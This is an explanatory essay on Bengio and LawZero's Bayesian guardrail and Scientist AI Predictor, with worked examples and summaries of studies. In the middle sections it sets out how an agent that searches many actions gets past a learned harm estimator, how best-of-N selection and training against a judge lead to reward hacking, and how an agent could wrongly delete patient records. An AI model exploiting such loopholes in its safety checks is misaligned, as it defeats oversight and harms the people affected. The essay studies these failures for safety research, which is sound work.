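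Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up over many actions. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. At 1% each, the chance is still 22%. A guardrail for an agent that takes thousands of actions would therefore need a much lower per-action threshold.

In the game, each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. At α = 0.01 there is no guarantee. Before the first reward, when all the theories are equally probable, the plausible set at that α would contain only 100 of the 1,024, chosen by the tie-breaking rule.

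In a separate test without guardrails or deaths, Bengio and colleagues measured how often the highest estimate in the plausible set exceeded the true harm probability. For larger values of α, it did so much more often than the proposition guarantees, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the highest estimate was usually too low when α was large. As with the averages in earlier sections, the overall rate of safe estimates was good even though the estimates for the most dangerous arms were poor.

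The experiment computed its posterior exactly, so it did not test an amortized one. A program can update 1,024 theories after every reward, but lists of 100 positions would give about 10³⁰ theories, too many to update one by one. Amortizing the posterior is meant to make such cases feasible, but correcting for the network's errors remains an open problem. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the paper assumes access to a Bayesian oracle and that obtaining one is the hard part.

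### How a small error in the posterior can remove the warning

Suppose again that an AI agent is about to run a command on a hospital's patient database, and three theories are consistent with the logs. Under theory A, the command archives old records. Under theory B, it archives them and locks the database for a few minutes. Under theory C, it deletes live records. The guardrail blocks any action with an estimated harm above 0.01, and α is also 0.01.

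| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Average harm | Highest plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.9 | | |
| Correct posterior | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0193 | 0.9 |
| Network's posterior | 0.919 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.005 |

With the correct posterior, the average harm is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0193, so a guardrail that uses the average blocks the command. Theory C is also in the plausible set, because its posterior of 0.02 is above 0.01 × 1. The pessimistic guardrail therefore uses 0.9 and blocks the command too.

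The network gives theory C a posterior of 0.001 instead of 0.02 and moves the difference to theory A. The KL divergence between the two posteriors is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.919) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.001) = −0.019 + 0.060 = 0.041 nats.

This error is small compared with those in the first section's test with eight separate peaks, where both the amortized network and MCMC ended more than 0.25 nats from the true posterior. Yet it lowers the average harm to 0.0022 and removes theory C from the plausible set, because C's posterior of 0.001 is below the 0.01 cutoff. The highest remaining harm probability is theory B's 0.005, so both guardrails allow the command. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 would also allow it, though narrowly. With the network's posterior, the product of posterior and harm probability is 0.000919 for theory A and 0.0009 for theory C, so this guardrail picks theory A.

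The command would still pass under both the average and the plausible set if the network made a smaller error and cut theory C's posterior only by about half, to 0.0096. The resulting posterior distribution would be only 0.004 nats from the correct one.

The input in this example doesn't need to be rare. A theory with a low posterior contributes little to the KL divergence even on a common input, but it can account for nearly all of the expected harm. If the input is also rare, the error affects the training loss even less.

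A standard coverage test could miss it too. Under both posteriors, the smallest set of theories with at least 95% of the probability contains A and B but not C, so a test at the 95% level would use the same set for both. A tester would have to check coverage at levels well above 98%, which requires many cases in which an improbable theory turned out to be true.

By Pinsker's inequality, an error of K nats in the posterior changes the average harm by at most √(K/2). The correct average is 0.0093 above the threshold, so an error below 2 × 0.0093² = 0.00017 nats could not change the decision. This limit is for the worst case, and most errors of 0.001 nats would not change the decision either. For the plausible set, no error limit works in every case, because an arbitrarily small error can remove a theory that is just above the cut-off.

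The direction of the KL divergence also matters. Neural posterior estimation minimizes the direction used above, which becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a theory that might be true. Variational autoencoders use the opposite direction, in which the network's error is only 0.016 nats and would be only 0.020 if it dropped theory C entirely. *IV-ICL* (2026), which uses an amortized network to bound treatment effects, describes the first direction as essential for valid bounds. But even in that direction, the penalty for ignoring theory C comes from training cases in which theory C is true. If there are none, training doesn't directly penalize the network for dropping it.

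Bengio argues that approximate posteriors can converge to the correct ones with more computation, even without more data about the world. If so, this method would become safer as computers improve, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe get worse with more computing power. But the argument describes what happens as computation grows without limit, and a developer has to stop training at some point.

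### When an agent searches for actions that pass

We have so far assumed that the network's errors are independent of what the agent does. But Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent can exploit loopholes just by considering many actions, even if it doesn't understand the estimator.

Suppose the estimator wrongly scores one candidate action in 10,000 as safe. If the agent considers only one action, the chance of meeting such an error is 0.01%. If it considers 10,000 independently drawn candidates, the chance of meeting at least one is

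1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

With 50,000 candidates, it is more than 99%.

An agent that considers many actions may come across some that were wrongly approved, but if it picks at random among the actions that pass, its chance of picking one of these stays close to one in 10,000. The chance rises if the wrongly approved actions also look best to the agent. For example, deleting live records might be the quickest way to free up disk space, just as the arms with the highest rewards in the bandit game were the most likely to explode.

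Calibration does not protect against an agent that favors actions whose harm is underestimated. Suppose an estimator assigns a harm probability of 0.1% to each of a million actions, and exactly 1,000 of them are harmful. The estimates are correct on average, but an agent that prefers those 1,000 actions will cause harm every time. Statisticians call a related problem the *winner's curse*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it to training a model of an objective and then optimizing against that model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that neither accuracy nor calibration nor a second model trained on held-out data is enough to rule out false gains.

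Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a process similar to an agent searching past a guardrail. A language model generates N replies, a learned safety filter removes some of them, and a learned reward model picks the highest-scoring of the rest. In a toy version, 39% of replies were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but also passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward estimates were much noisier for the unsafe replies, so those replies usually got the highest scores. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of selected replies that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. This share did not increase with N when the selection was made at random from the replies that passed.

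The effect was smaller with real language models. The researchers generated 256 replies to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to decide which selected replies were unsafe. They then repeated the selection with a different reward model but the same replies and filter.

| Reward model | Unsafe selections, N = 1 | Unsafe selections, N = 256 | Part at N = 256 where an unsafe reply beat a safe one |
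|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

More searching increased the harm with one reward model and reduced it with the other. The filter made the same errors in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked safe and unsafe replies. A guardrail's safety therefore depends partly on what the agent is optimizing for, which no test of the estimator alone can measure.

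Wachi and colleagues also prove that this problem can occur even when average errors are small. In their construction, the safety filter wrongly passes a share ε of outputs, and the reward model ranks those outputs highest. The chance of selecting an unsafe output from N candidates is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, although the typical (root-mean-square) errors of both models shrink with √ε. If ε is one in 10,000, the filter's typical error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the chance of selecting an unsafe output from 10,000 candidates is still the 63% calculated above.

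Searching against a learned score can also make ordinary answers worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer each reasoning question many times and used a reward model to select one answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a harder and less familiar set of tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods.

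More training data allows more searching, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a reward model trained on M comparisons between pairs of responses. They measure the amount of searching by K, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the original ones, which is about ln N − 1 when picking the best of many. The improvement in true quality is at most

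σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of responses relevant to a given question. When K exceeds the logarithm, further searching cannot raise this limit and may exploit errors in the reward model. In this model, the number of candidates worth searching therefore grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model as the measure of true quality. The predicted growth with √(ln M) explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best improvement, although growth with ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. Both this study and the one by Yu and colleagues measure average quality, not rare harm, so they support the general mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often a guardrail would fail.

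### Training a model against a harm estimator

The most direct evidence about harm estimators is more encouraging. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to get low harm scores from Jev, a commercial judge that outputs only a probability. The reward for a reply to a harmful prompt was one minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. If training had mainly taught the models to exploit Jev's errors, the number of harmful replies that Jev confidently rated harmless should have risen.

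According to the main reference judge, the rate of harmful replies that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, significantly in seven of them. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to harmful prompts. But these replies usually became a larger share of the remaining harm. For example, if training cuts the harms that a judge catches from 90 to 15 and those it misses from 10 to 5, the total falls by 80%, but the missed share rises from 10% to 25%. A developer who relied on the judge's scores would then overestimate the improvement.

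The result depended on the form of the reward. When Lee and colleagues replaced the probability reward with one that was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 if it was above, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. Jev's errors were the same with both rewards, so the threshold changed what the models learned. A guardrail that allows or blocks actions gives a similar yes-or-no signal, so an agent that learns from being blocked could plausibly develop the same problem. When the judge was WildGuard and the reward was a probability, a second reference judge measured a significant rise in one of two runs.

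Lee and colleagues also had people check 200 replies from the end of training. The reviewers labelled as harmful only 13.3% of the replies that a reference judge had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, so comparisons between judges may greatly overstate the problem. But the reviewers also found ten harmful replies that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The reviewers often disagreed, so some of these cases may be ambiguous. The sample is small, but it suggests that adding a stronger model as a second judge may not correct the first judge's confident errors.

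These results are compatible with those of Wachi and colleagues because the incentives differed. Lee and colleagues rewarded their models for low harm scores, which a model can often get by refusing. In the selection experiments, the reward model ranked replies by something other than the safety filter's score. An agent behind a guardrail is closer to the selection experiments, because it has its own task and only needs to keep its harm score below the threshold.

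### Cautious sampling, safety margins and Monte Carlo checks

Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for cautious theories, so that the guardrail does not have to examine every theory at run time. The network would sample theories at a low *temperature*, which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring ones. In the hospital example, if the score is the posterior times the harm probability and the posterior is correct, the network would sample theory C 93% of the time at the ordinary temperature and almost always at lower temperatures.

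With the network's posterior, theory C would still come up 41% of the time at the ordinary temperature, although its posterior is only 0.001. That is a large improvement over sampling from the posterior alone. Lowering the temperature would eventually make C come up less often, because theory A's product is slightly higher and the samples would concentrate on A. Cautious sampling helps find dangerous theories, but it does not correct their posteriors.

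A developer could also add a safety margin. In the example, the network's estimate of 0.0022 is about nine times too low, so lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 would block the command. But it would also block a command that has a harm probability of 0.0011 and will almost certainly archive old records. Lowering α to 0.0005 would keep theory C in the plausible set, but the bandit experiment shows that a low α can block nearly everything. No fixed margin is enough if the error can be arbitrarily large, and the developer has few examples for estimating the largest errors.

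A margin can instead vary with how unfamiliar the input looks. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracted its prediction error from each answer's score. Choosing among 512 candidates by this adjusted score raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder tasks. The network had trained only on the mathematics problems, so the penalty also helped on unfamiliar tasks. On the harder tasks, using the penalty alone did better still, at 22.1%. Such a penalty may miss a dangerous input that looks ordinary, such as a command that deletes live records but closely resembles one that archives old ones.

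Restricting the search limits how far selection can increase the harm. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a share κ of the outputs that pass a filter is unsafe, the share of unsafe selections is at most

κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)),

where C measures how strongly the selection favours some of these outputs over others. C is 1 for random selection. If κ is one in 10,000 and C is 2, the bound is about 1%, however many candidates the agent considers. That is far below 63% but still about 100 times the original rate. The restriction can also be counterproductive when the ranking favours safe replies. With the Skywork reward model, their restricted method picked unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for unrestricted selection.

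Monte Carlo methods such as importance sampling can correct the posterior itself if a program can calculate each theory's likelihood. In the hospital example, theory C would get a weight of 0.02/0.001 = 20, which restores its correct contribution. But 100 samples from the network's posterior would miss theory C 90% of the time, and it would take about 3,000 samples to include it with 95% probability.

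Combining the two methods works better here. If the program samples theories in proportion to the product of the network's posterior and the harm probability, ten samples would miss theory C only about 0.5% of the time. Reweighting can then correct for both the cautious sampling and the network's error. The combination still fails if the network's posterior for the dangerous theory is close to zero. If theory C's posterior were one in a billion, fewer than one sample in a million would select it.

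These checks give up some of the speed gained by amortization. A developer could reserve them for actions that would be catastrophic under at least one theory on a fixed list, whatever posterior the network gives that theory. Unlike the cascades in the previous section, this would not rely on the network to detect its own mistakes, but someone would have to think of the dangerous theories in advance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a second network suggest relevant explanations for each question, and proves a separate safety theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor.

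## The Scientist AI Predictor and its guarantee about typical queries

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, plans to base its Bayesian guardrail on a trained network instead of an exact posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe the design, which they call Scientist AI, and argue that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it. Their argument is strongest for harms that would require many wrong answers, and it gives little assurance when a single underestimate of harm on a rare query is enough to cause the harm.

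### How the Predictor answers a query

The central network, the *Predictor*, takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, and outputs Q(y|x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is P_n(y|x), the posterior that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss J(Q) that equals zero only when Q matches P_n on every query.

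Before training, software would sort the records into facts and *communication acts*. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. A sentence from a website is a communication act, recorded as something a certain source wrote on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate whether it is true. For example, the Predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society claims the Earth is accelerating upward, but would not take the claim as fact. This is meant to let the network explain what people write without imitating their goals. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but do not provide a finished algorithm.

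The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass, or more slowly with the help of a second network, the *Explainer*. The Explainer proposes statements that might explain the case, the Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system averages over them. If the explanations z exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, the slower answer approximates

Σ Q(z|x) × Q(y|x, z), summed over all z.

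In the first section's hospital example, the direct answer might be a 1% chance of harm. The slower route would be to estimate the chance of harm separately for archiving old records and for deleting live ones, then weight each estimate by how likely the command is to do that. This could give 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor for the probability of a harmful event H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

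logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55% and the chance that releasing this figure leads to harm at 30%, so the system returns "noprediction" instead. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75, which multiplies the odds by about 42.

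This rule responds to relative increases in risk. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%. The guardrail could therefore block an action with a small chance of catastrophe that a fixed 5% threshold would allow, but it needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities to do so.

The comparison also needs both estimates to be right. Suppose the correct probability of harm is 1% if the system releases the answer and 0.1% if it doesn't. If the Predictor gives 1% for both, the calculated increase is zero and the system releases the answer. Overestimating the background risk can therefore be as dangerous as underestimating the risk of release.

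Bengio and colleagues also replace any probability below a small floor with the floor, to avoid infinite log-odds. If the floor were one in 10,000, a rise from one in a billion to one in 10,000 would not change the resulting value.

### Confident answers that the posterior does not support

Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about queries on which the Predictor is confident and the posterior is not. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, they define the failure set as all queries for which

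- Q(y|x) < ρ/2 but P_n(y|x) > ρ, or
- Q(y|x) > 1 − ρ/2 but P_n(y|x) < 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 0.04, for example, the Predictor fails if it outputs less than 2% when the posterior is above 4%. The rare error in the first section, where the network outputs 0.01 and the correct probability is 0.5, is clearly such a failure. A Predictor has *epistemic caution* if, for every ρ, the probability that a query falls in the failure set approaches zero as training continues.

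That probability depends on which queries people and programs send to the deployed system. Writing λ for the distribution of those queries and Q_t for the Predictor after t training steps, Bengio and colleagues assume that there is a margin δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

λ( |Q_t(y|x) − P_n(y|x)| > δ_t ) → 0.

Both the error margin δ_t and the share of queries outside it shrink to zero. Epistemic caution follows because every failure involves an error larger than ρ/2, and δ_t eventually falls below that. The convergence is an assumption, so the result is no stronger than the reasons for believing that training will converge.

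Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the Predictor's main limitation, which is that it may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach conditions nobody has tested.

Rare errors can still be numerous. If the Predictor's estimate falls outside the margin on one query in a million, and the system handles a billion queries a day, it would make about 1,000 such errors a day. Most would probably do no harm, because they would concern harmless subjects or overstate a risk. If one in 100 led the guardrail to miss a serious danger, it would miss ten a day.

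Confirming the error rate would also be difficult. A tester would need the millions of error-free queries that the 3/n rule requires and the correct posterior for each one, which usually takes too much computation to calculate. The rate also applies only to queries drawn from the distribution λ. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will pass changes that distribution, so the share of errors could rise even if the Predictor stayed the same.

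The guardrail can err even on a query inside the margin, because the margin is a difference between probabilities while the guardrail compares log-odds. Suppose the margin and the posterior probability of harm are both 0.001, and the Predictor outputs 0.00001. The estimate counts as accurate because it is off by only 0.00099, but it is 100 times too low, an error of 4.6 in log-odds. Further training would shrink the margin and confine this problem to smaller probabilities, which still matter if the harm is catastrophic.

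### The safety theorem

The theorem about safety addresses a different concern, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors together bring about a harmful event. To define a dangerous Predictor, Bengio and colleagues use the posterior to compare two policies, deploying the guarded Predictor and always withholding answers:

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | deploy guarded Q) − logit P_n(H | always withhold).

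Negative values count as zero. The Predictor is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit A_safe. If designers set A_safe at 0.69, for example, a Predictor is dangerous when deploying it more than doubles the odds of H.

Training involves chance, because the network starts with random weights and sees examples in a random order. It can therefore end in many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort these into narrow *loss bands*, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training loss. They then define two quantities:

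- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The dangerous share in each band can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands can't either. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the arguments that both are small.

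The argument about C_bad relies on *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues argue that without any reward for such effects, training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors over others with the same loss. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some property that affects training, such as unusually small gradients.

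For R_shell, they describe a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

The numbers are only illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the share depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If a single learned mistake, such as treating a certain tone as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors together, the share would be 1%. Neural networks reuse what they learn across similar inputs, so at least some of these errors are likely to occur together.

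Bengio and colleagues suggest a test in which researchers train networks from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would support it only weakly. By the 3/n rule, finding none among 300 independently trained networks would show only that the rate of dangerous ones is probably below 1%.

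The safety case also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could miss it. Small permitted risks can also accumulate. If the increases from separate answers add up, a total limit of 0.69 divided evenly among a million answers leaves 0.00000069 for each, which changes the odds by less than one part in a million. How to divide the total among individual answers remains future work.

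### One underestimate in a rare region

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computation. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise lists one-off honest mistakes among the risks that the safety case does not cover by itself. An isolated underestimate in a rare region is usually such a mistake.

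The formal definition of a dangerous Predictor is broader than this stated scope, because it depends only on how much deployment raises the odds of harm, whether through one error or 10,000. Suppose a guardrail checks a billion commands a day across many hospitals and wrongly approves one kind of command that makes up one in a billion of them. Each such command has a 50% chance of destroying patient records. The chance of at least one such loss within a week is then about 97%, so the Predictor is dangerous under any sensible limit.

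The theorem still holds in this case, but its bound may be useless because a large share of Predictors could have an error like this one. An idealized model in the paper's appendix shows how much the number of errors required matters. In the model, all Predictors in a band have the same total squared error, and each Predictor's error points in a random direction among d independent dimensions. Harm depends on m of these dimensions.

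With d = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the harmful dimensions contain 0.01% of the squared error on average. If a Predictor is dangerous only when at least 1% of its squared error is in those dimensions, the model's bound on the share of dangerous Predictors is about e^(−18,100). If harm instead depends on one dimension, and an error of typical size is enough to cause it, about 32% of Predictors have an error at least that large. In half of those, or 16% of all Predictors, the error understates harm.

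A very large error in a single dimension would again be extremely rare in this model. But an error's size is measured by its effect on the training loss, which is tiny for an error in a rare region. An underestimate large enough to cause a catastrophe can therefore count as a small error, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare doesn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors may be much more common if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss. Errors on rarely sampled queries lie in such directions.

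Consequence invariance doesn't solve this problem. It removes one way training could introduce harmful errors, but errors on rare queries can persist because training only weakly penalizes them.

The guarantee is more useful for harms that develop gradually than for harms that a single mistaken approval can cause. If a chatbot needs thousands of approvals to harm its users, one mistaken approval matters little as long as the guardrail blocks the rest. Bengio and colleagues also discuss AIs escaping human oversight or accumulating power, which might require many steps too. But one mistaken approval can be enough for an AI to delete a database. The toxin query in LawZero's example also needs only one wrong estimate to get through, although deliberate misuse is outside the theorem's stated scope.

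### Giving safety queries a minimum weight

One of the paper's requirements partly addresses the neglect of rare inputs in an average loss. The training loss is an average over queries drawn from a distribution π:

J(Q) = E_(x,y)~π [ loss on query (x, y) ].

Bengio and colleagues require π to give a total weight of at least τ_s to *safety queries*. These include all of the guardrail's questions about harm and every query whose answer could change the probability of the harmful event.

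Suppose safety queries would naturally make up 0.1% of the training queries and the developer raises this to 10%. The table shows the effect on two regions, assuming the error of 1.61 nats per query from the first section and a training set of 100 million queries.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safety queries | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected training examples, natural weight | 100 | 0.1 |
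| Expected training examples, 10% weight | 10,000 | 10 |
| Added to the average loss, natural weight (nats) | 0.0000016 | 0.0000000016 |
| Added to the average loss, 10% weight (nats) | 0.00016 | 0.00000016 |

The change increases the weight of both regions a hundredfold. Region A now has enough examples for the network to learn from. Region B has only ten, and its error still has no noticeable effect on the average. Training only on safety queries would increase Region B's weight by another factor of ten at most. The minimum applies to safety queries as a group, so a developer can meet it with common questions about mild or familiar dangers.

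A developer could set a separate minimum for each kind of harm, but would have to list the kinds in advance. Bengio and colleagues also require equal weights for any two queries that differ only by certain relabellings of equally likely futures. This keeps training neutral between outcomes but limits how narrowly a developer can target one disaster.

Unlike a harm classifier that learns from labelled incidents, the Predictor could be trained on questions about disasters that have never happened, because its loss measures disagreement with a posterior. The self-consistency losses in scientific inference have the same advantage, but they were less reliable when a network also had to learn the likelihood. The Predictor could have the same problem because it would have to learn nearly all of its conditional probabilities.

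### Margins, abstention and slower answers

Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative margins for safety decisions. If the Predictor's error is usually at most one percentage point and the guardrail should block risks above 5%, the developer can set the threshold at 4%. This compensates for any error of up to one point. But the 1,000 daily errors in the earlier example are by definition larger than that, and an output of 1% would pass either threshold even if the correct probability were 50%.

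Bengio and colleagues also recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. This has the same weakness as cascades that send uncertain requests to a larger model, because a confident error doesn't trigger abstention. As future work, they suggest estimating the Predictor's error explicitly and adjusting the threshold to match. A network trained to make that estimate would also need examples from the rare region. Abstaining may also be harmful, for example when someone needs an answer in an emergency, and they say that such cases need separate analysis.

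The slower route through the Explainer can correct some errors in the direct answer. In the hospital example, it raised the estimated probability of harm from 1% to 8%, because the Predictor had the relevant probabilities but had combined them badly. But if the Predictor gave deletion a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would be only 0.18%, which is lower than the direct answer.

The Explainer is also an amortized network, so it may fail to propose an unusual explanation. Even when it proposes the right explanation, a small random sample can miss that explanation if its estimated probability is low.

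*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how well the two routes agree in seven current language models. Each model read a few short records, such as a news source's past accuracy or a machine's inspection log. In separate calls, it gave the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden explanation, and the probability of the event under each explanation. Potash then compared the direct answer with the average over explanations, and both with the correct probability. The table shows the gaps between the two answers, and their errors against the correct probability, in log-odds.

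| Model | Average gap between the two answers | Error of direct answer when the gap was at most 0.1 | Error of direct answer when the gap was above 0.5 | Cases where averaging was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 49% |
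| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 44% |

The averaged answer was more accurate than the direct one in fewer than half of the cases for every model, but a large gap between the two was a useful warning of error in the direct answer. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had roughly two to five times the error of those with a gap of at most 0.1, though GPT-6.1 Sol had only two cases above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had only four. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

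Asking again does not always remove the disagreement. For three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro), Potash found substantial gaps that persisted across rewordings of the same question. The gaps varied from item to item, so a single correction for each model would not remove them. Longer reasoning did not predict better agreement.

A guardrail could abstain when its fast and slow answers disagree, but both answers could agree and still be wrong. They depend on the same network, which may give too little probability to the dangerous explanation each time. LawZero intends to train the network to make the answers agree, which could make disagreement a less useful warning sign if training removes the disagreement without correcting the error.

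Potash's results provide little evidence about rare harms. The test kept only questions whose correct answers and explanation probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so it did not test whether a model can recognize a 1% chance of disaster. It also used ordinary language models, without the training that LawZero proposes.

### Outside criticism and LawZero's experiments

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics argue the approach would be less technically sound in practice than in theory. They also argue that it may arrive too late, because leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors at the time, but training a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even without a guarantee that this one will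 work.

Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Investment affects the guarantee because the convergence assumption depends on the amount of computation, and a Predictor trained with less computation may leave many more queries outside its error margin.

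The July paper proposes experiments but reports no tests of a trained Predictor. LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper, which does not measure the accuracy of harm estimates. It found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers mask some of their internal activations or add noise to them, and that the models often identified the affected sentence perfectly. This may help researchers study whether a model can tell that it is in training.

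LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would first serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.
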